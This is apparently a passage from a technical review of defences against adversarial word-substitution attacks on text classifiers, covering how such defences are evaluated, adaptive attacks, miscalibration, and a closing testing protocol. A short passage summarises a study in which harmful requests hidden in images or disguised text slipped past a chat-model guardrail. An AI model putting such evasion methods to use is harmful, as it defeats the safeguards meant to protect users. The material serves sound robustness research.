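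|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Mⱼ is the steepest slope that F can have in input j. Tⱼₖ limits the curvature, which is how much the slope in one input changes as another input changes. Suppose a text scores 1.8, and for all permitted substitutes the slope term is at most 1.2 and the curvature term at most 0.3. The score can then fall by at most 1.5, so no permitted substitutions can change the label. The curvature term matters for substitutions that do more harm together than separately. S-GBT adds both limits to the training loss, so the network learns to keep them small.

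Bouri and colleagues' proof holds only for the listed substitutes, at most eight per word, and doesn't cover inserted or deleted words. The attacks in their tests normally take substitutes from three sources, a dictionary, synonym vectors and the HowNet database, which shows how hard it would be to list every plausible substitute in advance.

The price in clean accuracy can be high. The table shows it for the two older kinds of network that S-GBT supports.

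| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, S-GBT |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, film reviews | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Recurrent, film reviews | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! questions | 72.6% | 63.3% |
| Recurrent, Yahoo! questions | 74.7% | 66.4% |

Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for the convolutional network on Yahoo! questions. They attacked 1,000 texts that the network had labelled correctly, and 90.7% kept their labels, but this does not prove that those labels are safe from other attacks. Since the network labels only 63.3% of clean texts correctly, its accuracy under attack over all texts would be about 57%, still far above the figure of about 4% for ordinary training.

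The guarantee for MaskPure, by Gietz and Kalita, needs no such list, but it also covers substitutions that change the meaning. If it covers one changed word in "a slow film but superb acting", the label has to stay "positive" even if "superb" becomes "dreadful". A classifier that met this standard would sometimes have to misclassify short texts.

### Does localisation still limit these defences?

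DDM depends heavily on finding the altered words. Yang and colleagues chose the 20% of tokens to mask by rarity, by WDR's deletion scores, or by MLMD, which uses a masked language model, and kept everything else the same. The table shows the results under TextFooler.

| How DDM chose the tokens | Film reviews: altered tokens found | Film reviews: accuracy | Film-review sentences: altered tokens found | Film-review sentences: accuracy |
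|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 88.8% | 76.3% | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| WDR | 94.4% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 66.7% |
| MLMD | 94.7% | 86.5% | 73.1% | 67.0% |

On film reviews, MLMD found 5.9 percentage points more of the altered tokens than rarity did, and accuracy rose by 10.2 points. This closed about two-thirds of the gap to the clean accuracy of 91.9%, although DDM restored none of the original words. Not restoring them therefore probably lowers accuracy by no more than the remaining 5 points. On the short sentences, even MLMD missed more than a quarter of the altered tokens, and accuracy stayed 25 points below the clean level. WDR also did better than rarity despite label shift, so the shift does less harm when a defence can safely mask a fifth of the text.

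In another experiment, Yang and colleagues improved accuracy by leaving some suspicious tokens visible. They masked each one with a probability of 60%, put a mask in front of it with a probability of 30%, and otherwise left it alone, so about 40% stayed visible. Compared with masking every suspicious token, this raised average accuracy over four attacks from 69.1% to 71.4% on film-review sentences and from 80.5% to 82.3% on long reviews. They attribute the gain to the context this preserves, but the added randomness may also have confused the attacks.

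Localisation can be the bottleneck only for defences that use the positions of suspicious words, as DDM, DISP and TextShield do. DiffuseDef, PURE and S-GBT don't use them, so a perfect list of altered words wouldn't change how they work. DiffuseDef's 84.5% on news under TextFooler is close to DDM's 82.3%, though the test settings may have differed. RAPID doesn't need the positions either, but it has to detect which texts an attacker has altered, and its accuracy fell sharply when its detector missed CLARE's texts.

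## Do published robustness scores measure robustness?

Accuracy under attack depends on the test as well as on the defence. Researchers decide what the attacker can query and which texts to count, and either choice can change a score by more than the gap between competing defences. DiffuseDef and DDM, for example, score within three points of each other on news under TextFooler.

### Stored texts or a live attack

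In a static evaluation, researchers attack the undefended classifier, store the altered texts, and then run them through the defence. In a harder test, they attack the classifier and the defence together. Each query then returns the classifier's result for the text as rebuilt by the defence, so the attacker can keep searching for a change that still fools the classifier after rebuilding.

In the toy classifier, suppose the attacker can replace "superb" with either "tremendous" (+0.4) or "fine" (+0.6), and the defence replaces rare words with common ones. An attacker who targets the classifier alone picks "tremendous" because it lowers the score more. The defence changes it to "great" (+2.0), which returns the score to 1.3, and this counts as a successful repair in the static test. An attacker who queries the classifier and defence together sees that "tremendous" has failed and tries "fine".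 The defence doesn't replace "fine" because it is a common word, so the score is −0.1 and the label flips.

The choice of texts matters too. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attacker flips 60 of those. A defence then corrects 30 of the 60 stored texts and leaves all other labels as they were. When the attacker starts again against classifier and defence together, 55 of the 90 texts flip. (All these numbers are invented.)

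| Test | Correct without the defence | Correct with the defence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored texts, successful attacks only | 0 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 50 points |
| Stored texts, all test texts | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 30 points |
| Attack on classifier and defence together | 30 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 5 points |

A paper could report any of the three gains truthfully. Keeping only successful attacks sets the undefended score to zero, which makes the gain look large. It also hides some of the errors the defence introduces. If the defence made the classifier mislabel 10 of the 30 texts that had withstood the attack, the second row would fall to 50 of 100, but the first row would stay the same.

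Mask-Defense's restoration rates of 66% to 79% are scores of the first kind. RAPID's repair rate is even narrower because it excludes attacked texts that the detector missed.

*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reports both kinds of test on BERT, using short film-review sentences. It compares four ways of changing a text at random before classification. In the table, "live" means the attack ran against the classifier and defence together.

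| Change before classification | TextFooler, stored | TextFooler, live | BERT-ATTACK, stored | BERT-ATTACK, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 36.2% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Synonyms for random words | 59.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 68.5% |
| Inserted adverbs | 54.9% | 71.0% | 43.7% | 61.0% |
| Words from a masked language model | 57.2% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 59.5% |
| Translation into another language and back | 76.6% | 36.0% | 54.1% | 8.5% |

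Back-translation was the best of the four defences on stored texts, but in the live test accuracy was no higher than with no defence. Wang and colleagues explain that the translator is itself a neural network, so a live attack can exploit it. This result matters for TextShelter, which relies on back-translation to undo synonym swaps.

The other three changes did better in the live test than on stored texts. They undo some attacks, and they also disrupt the attacker's search, as RMLM's random corruption probably did. A stored test doesn't measure this disruption because the search is already over. The live score therefore combines both effects, and both tests are needed to tell how much each contributes.

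The results of training the classifier on texts with inserted adverbs support this explanation. The training raised accuracy on stored BERT-ATTACK texts from 43.7% to 50.6%, but lowered accuracy in the live test from 61.0% to 38.5%. A classifier that reacts less to the adverbs probably gives the attacker steadier scores.

Testing on stored texts also favours every model except the one the texts were made to fool. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered texts to fool Jev, a model that chooses among options supplied with each request, and gave the same texts to five other models. Changes made by SememePSO, a word-level attack, fooled Jev on 37.4% of the inputs and the others on 4.7% to 18.5%. The other models may be somewhat more robust, but an attack aimed at them would probably have fooled them more often.

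The final text benchmark in *DecisionRobust* favours altered texts that fool several models. This makes it a demanding test, but error rates on it don't estimate how often an attack succeeds. On its 141 altered texts, Jev's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 27.0%, the lowest of 30 models.

### Limits on the attacker

By 2021, papers on defences used such different lists of substitutes, query limits and permitted changes that readers could not compare their results. Li and colleagues responded that year with TextDefender, the benchmark mentioned earlier, which tested eleven defences under the same four limits.

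The first limit, a minimum similarity between the original and altered texts, is meant to keep people from noticing the attack. The second caps the number of substitutes per word. Longer lists make attacks more successful, but the added words are less likely to be synonyms. Li and colleagues chose 50 substitutes because accuracy under attack hardly fell with more. The third caps the share of words changed, since most attacks had no cap and some altered every word in a sentence.

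The fourth limit allows 50 queries for each word of the text, roughly enough for a greedy search to try every substitute once. That is 2,200 queries for an average news item and 10,400 for an average film review. Li and colleagues argue that unlimited queries would be unfair to defenders, because almost no model stays accurate under a massive search. This is a good reason to compare defences under a common limit, but a real attacker with more patience would not stick to it.

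The best defence depended on the attack. On news under TextFooler, FreeLB++, which trains the classifier on harmful shifts to its word vectors, scored highest at 51.5%, compared with 19.1% for ordinary BERT. Under BERT-ATTACK, RanMASK, which classifies many randomly masked copies of the text, scored 49.5% and FreeLB++ scored 41.8%. None of the eleven defences tries to find and replace the altered words, so the benchmark does not rank methods such as DISP or TextShield. All the classifiers were versions of BERT, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

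Three of the defences in the benchmark use a list of synonyms. Their accuracy on news under TextFooler was 11 to 16 points higher when they used the attacker's own list than when they used a different one. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers not use the attacker's list in a defence.

### Scores that rise because the attacker gets poor feedback

If the classifier's confidence tells TextFooler and similar attacks little, accuracy under attack rises even when just as many harmful substitutions exist as before.

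Voting has this effect, as the MaskPure results showed. Li and colleagues found a larger effect with SAFER, a defence that replaces random words with synonyms in many copies of a text. On news under TextFooler, SAFER scored 31.8% when it averaged the classifier's raw outputs and 78.6% when it reported each label's share of the votes. RanMASK's score rose from 21.5% to 68.6% with 5% of the words masked, but only from 37.9% to 47.9% with 90% masked. When the copies differ little, nearly all of them vote the same way, and the shares barely move until the text is close to the boundary. Heavy masking makes the votes vary more, so the attacker still learns something from them. Li and colleagues recommend averaging for proving that a defence works.

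A single classifier can hide the same information if it is extremely miscalibrated, meaning that its confidence is far from how often it is right. If it is almost 100% confident in every prediction, or always gives every label nearly the same probability, the attacker can't tell which changes help, so the search becomes very slow or fails. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the result an illusion of robustness.

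The toy classifier shows why this is an illusion. Suppose it turns a score s into a probability of "positive" with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The original review scores 1.8, which gives 85.8%. Deleting "acting" lowers the score to 1.5 and the probability to 81.8%, so the attacker sees that the word matters a little. If we multiply all the weights by 100, both probabilities become 100% to more than 60 decimal places. If we divide the weights by 1,000, both round to 50.0%. Neither change moves any score across zero, so the classifier gives every text the same label as before, and the same substitutions fool it.

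*Extreme Miscalibration* argues that some gains from adversarial training may come from this effect. Text Adversarial Purification and the strongest version of DiffuseDef both include such training, so their confidence is worth checking. A tester with access to the raw outputs can rescale them to a normal range before the attack without changing the predicted labels. An attack that uses only those labels should also be unaffected by this problem.

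### Attacks designed for the defence

An attack can run against a classifier and its defence together without taking account of how the defence works. TextFooler, for example, searches the same way whichever defence is used, whereas an adaptive attack changes its search to exploit the defence.

The obvious way for an attacker to adapt to a random defence is to average out the randomness. At each step of the attack's search, Wang and colleagues made several randomly changed copies of the candidate text and averaged the classifier's scores for them. This lowered accuracy by only 2 to 7 points in tests with TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK on four datasets.

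Averaging over a defence's randomness works well in attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker follows a gradient that randomness disturbs and averaging restores. Most text attackers instead try combinations from a finite list of substitutes. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging can then do little more than filter out altered texts that a random change would undo, and that an attacker with a limited number of queries may find few of the remaining ones.

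Their defence has another weak point that the averaging attack did not exploit. It applies random synonyms only to texts that a detector flags. In a separate experiment against undefended BERT, Wang and colleagues limited TextFooler to changes that such a detector would not flag. TextFooler still changed BERT's label on 41.9% of the long film reviews that BERT had classified correctly. If the full defence uses the same detector and threshold, these texts would reach the classifier unchanged, and accuracy would be about 54%. That is far below the 89.2% reported for ordinary TextFooler and the 87.3% for the averaging attack. For BERT-ATTACK, the same estimate is 76%, compared with 85.4% for the ordinary attack and 82.6% for the averaging attack. These estimates are rough because the defended classifier also had extra training, but they suggest that the averaging attack targeted the stronger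 half of the defence.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* found that, as of June 2026, no published adaptive attack had broken or audited Text Adversarial Purification, DiffuseDef or MaskPure, three of the best-known purification methods. Their published scores therefore don't show how well they withstand such attacks. SemAttack's results against DiffuseDef, and those of the attack RMLM's developers designed against their own defence, suggest that adaptive attacks would lower the scores.

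The survey contrasts this with research on images, where attackers have broken purifiers by computing gradients through the whole cleaning process. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attack on one purifier also defeats others in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They made small changes to the pixels of 500 photographs, using gradients through a fast diffusion-based purifier called DDIM and the classifier behind it. They then ran the altered images through eight other purifiers in front of the same classifier, without further adjustment.

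The altered images caused errors in 58.0% to 96.2% of cases, depending on the purifier. With DiffPure, a standard diffusion-based defence, the error rate was 63.6%, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary attack that targets only the classifier. Across the eight purifiers, the average error rate was about 79% for the adaptive attack and 16% for the ordinary one. The study's own averages, 80.4% and 25.7%, are higher because they include a classifier with no purifier. The attack did not cause all of these errors, since the purifiers alone caused errors on 2% to 13% of the unaltered images.

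The choice of purifier to attack mattered a lot. Images altered to defeat a simple blurring filter caused errors with DiffPure in only 7.4% of cases, so sharing a classifier is not enough for an attack to carry over. But the attacker had the exact classifier, which a real attacker might not have.

These percentages may not apply to text. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction the gradient indicates, but can't move a word partway from "superb" to "tremendous". A text defence that picks replacement words also interrupts the gradient, and an attacker who finds a harmful direction in the embedding space may find no permitted word in that direction. But back-translation failed against attackers who used only queries, so making gradients hard to use isn't enough to make a text defence safe. Researchers could run the same experiment on text by attacking one reconstruction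 defence and testing the altered texts on others.

### When the "error" is correct

All these scores count the original label as correct for the altered text. But that label became wrong when the attacker inserted "not" into the review of a charming journey, so a defence that restored "positive" there would be given credit for a wrong answer. The original label may also be wrong in the toy attack with "fine", since some readers would take "a slow film but fine acting" as lukewarm.

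A substitution that preserves a text's meaning normally preserves its correct label, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives an exception. If the task is to tell modern English from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. For some attacks, such as getting a plagiarised essay past a plagiarism checker, the altered text must also be grammatical.

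Many substitutes are not synonyms in context. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) gives examples from news items. In a report that a scientist had analysed a poisoned politician's blood, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage", which is a synonym only in another sense of the word. TextFooler changed a "stricken parent firm" to a "bereaved parenting corporation".

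Such changes damage the meaning but don't always change the label. The item about the politician is still world news, so a classifier that labels it sport has made a real error. Sentiment labels are more fragile because they may depend on a single word. The proper test is whether people would still give the altered text its original label.

To check whether attacks had changed the correct label, Lan and colleagues asked two other language models to label each altered input without seeing the original label. They accepted an attack only if both models still gave the original label. With this check, the success rate against Jev fell from 69.7% to 36.6%, counting an input as a success if any attack method worked on it.

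They also added two controls. In one, they sent Jev each unaltered input eight times, since the same request can produce different decisions. In the other, a language model paraphrased each input four times without feedback from Jev. The table shows how often at least one attempt caused an error, before and after the label check.

| Inputs | Unaltered, 8 attempts | Paraphrased, 4 attempts | TextFooler | SememePSO | Any attack |
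|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 film-review sentences | 0.0% | 2.0% → 1.0% | 30.6% → 12.2% | 64.3% → 13.3% | 96.9% → 70.4% |
| 204 knowledge questions | 1.0% | 2.0% → 1.0% | 83.8% → 6.9% | 92.2% → 19.1% | 99.5% → 52.0% |
| 97 messages, some of them spam | 2.1% | 5.2% → 0.0% | 11.3% → 2.1% | 23.7% → 8.2% | 83.5% → 54.6% |
| 30 security incidents | 10.0% | 13.3% → 3.3% | 20.0% → 3.3% | not run | 26.7% → 10.0% |

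On the film-review sentences, ordinary rewording and repeated requests caused almost no errors, so chance clearly doesn't explain the attacks' effect. On the security incidents, the attacks' success rate after the label check was 10.0%, the same as the error rate from sending the unaltered input eight times. With only 30 inputs, this test gives little evidence that the attacks did any valid harm.

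The label check also makes a larger query budget look less useful on the film-review sentences. SememePSO used an average of 2,027 queries per input across four datasets, compared with 329 for TextFooler. On the film-review sentences, it appeared to succeed twice as often as TextFooler, but after the check it was only about one point ahead. It kept a clearer lead on the knowledge questions, so the longer search did find some additional valid errors. The high rates for any attack come largely from Charmer, which alters characters and used an average of 5,756 queries.

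The checked rates may be too low because the check rejects any altered text that fools both Jev and one of the two checking models, even though a person might have kept the original label. The unchecked rates are almost certainly too high, so the true rates probably lie between the two. Human checks would narrow the range. Lan and colleagues had people judge every altered text in the final benchmark.

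An altered text can keep its label and still look strange. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) studies whether readers suspect that a computer has altered a text. It describes an earlier experiment in which judges saw an even mix of real film-review sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler. They judged 69.2% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Some altered sentences were much easier to spot than others. Only three of ten judges thought a person had written the sentence calling a film "restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities", but five thought a person had written another of the altered sentences.

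Tonni and colleagues therefore collected ratings of how suspicious a text looks on a scale, instead of yes-or-no answers. One missing letter, as in "gaced" for "graced", can pass for a typo, while several odd words in one sentence are much more suspicious. The researchers also trained a program to predict the ratings and used it to guide attacks towards texts that look less artificial.

How much it matters that an altered text looks suspicious depends on the attacker's aim. A phishing email has to convince its reader as well as get past the filter, but someone trying to get an insult past a content filter may not care if it reads oddly. Natural-looking attacks are a harder test for a defence that searches for odd words, but they are also harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues required attacks to avoid their detector, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on film-review sentences fell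 from 80.4% to 39.8%, and BERT-ATTACK's fell from 84.7% to 15.4%. A defence tested only on unrestricted attacks may therefore get most of its score from texts that many readers would have noticed anyway.

### How much of the score did the defence earn?

A defended classifier labels some attacked texts correctly that it would have labelled correctly without the defence. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *0%, 45%, or 99%* with guardrails, programs that screen requests before they reach a chat model. When a system refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail blocked it or the model itself refused. Papers usually report total refusals and credit them all to the guardrail.

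A guardrail's block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so its refusals are easy to count separately from the model's own. Zhang and colleagues used the same guardrail, models and set of requests in three settings. When the harmful request was inside an image, the guardrail accounted for 0% of the refusals because it read only text. It accounted for 41% to 45% when the attacker disguised the request in text, and 99% when the researchers let it read the undisguised request.

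No deployed guardrail could read the undisguised request, because the attacker never sends it. Zhang and colleagues traced the mistake to software that stores each prompt in a single field, without distinguishing what the attacker sent from what the benchmark records. They found the same problem in four other released testing programs, so researchers can give a defence access to the undisguised request without noticing. Another defence's largest measured benefit fell from 63 points to a statistically insignificant 3 when the defence could read only what the attacker had sent.

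The purification test that gave GPT-3.5 the correct label had the same kind of error, though it was disclosed. In a test of text repair, the clean text, the true label and the attacker's synonym list are all in the same program as the defence, so any of them could be passed to the defence by accident.

Researchers can also split the score of a reconstruction defence with no extra work, by recording the label of each attacked text with and without the rebuilding step. In the invented example at the start of this section, 60 of 100 stored texts were classified correctly after the defence, but 30 of those had been classified correctly without it, so the defence accounted for only half of its 60% score. The same record shows which correct labels the defence made wrong, which can't be seen from the total score.

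### A protocol for testing a reconstruction defence

1. Before testing, fix the attacker's limits: the source and number of substitutes, the share of words changed, the minimum similarity and the number of queries. Give the defence only the text that arrives, and keep the attacker's synonym list from it.
2. Measure accuracy on clean texts with and without the defence. If the defence is random, send each clean text several times, and include ordinary paraphrases, to learn how many errors occur with no attacker.
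3. Attack the classifier alone, store the results, and run them through the defence. Count every test text, including those that the attack failed to flip, the detector missed or the classifier mislabelled from the start.
4. Attack classifier and defence together. Let the attacker see average probabilities rather than votes, rescale extreme confidence first, and repeat the test with an attack that needs only labels.
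5. Design an attack for this defence. It should prefer substitutes that the defence tends to leave in place, avoid any detector, and average over random steps. Raise the query limit until accuracy stops falling, and report the whole curve.
6. Show people a random sample of the successful attacks, without the original label, and report accuracy with and without the texts whose label they would change.
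7. For each attacked text, record the label before and after rebuilding, so that repaired, spoiled and unaffected texts are separate. Where the defence replaces individual words, run the four-condition experiment on the same texts to find out which step failed.
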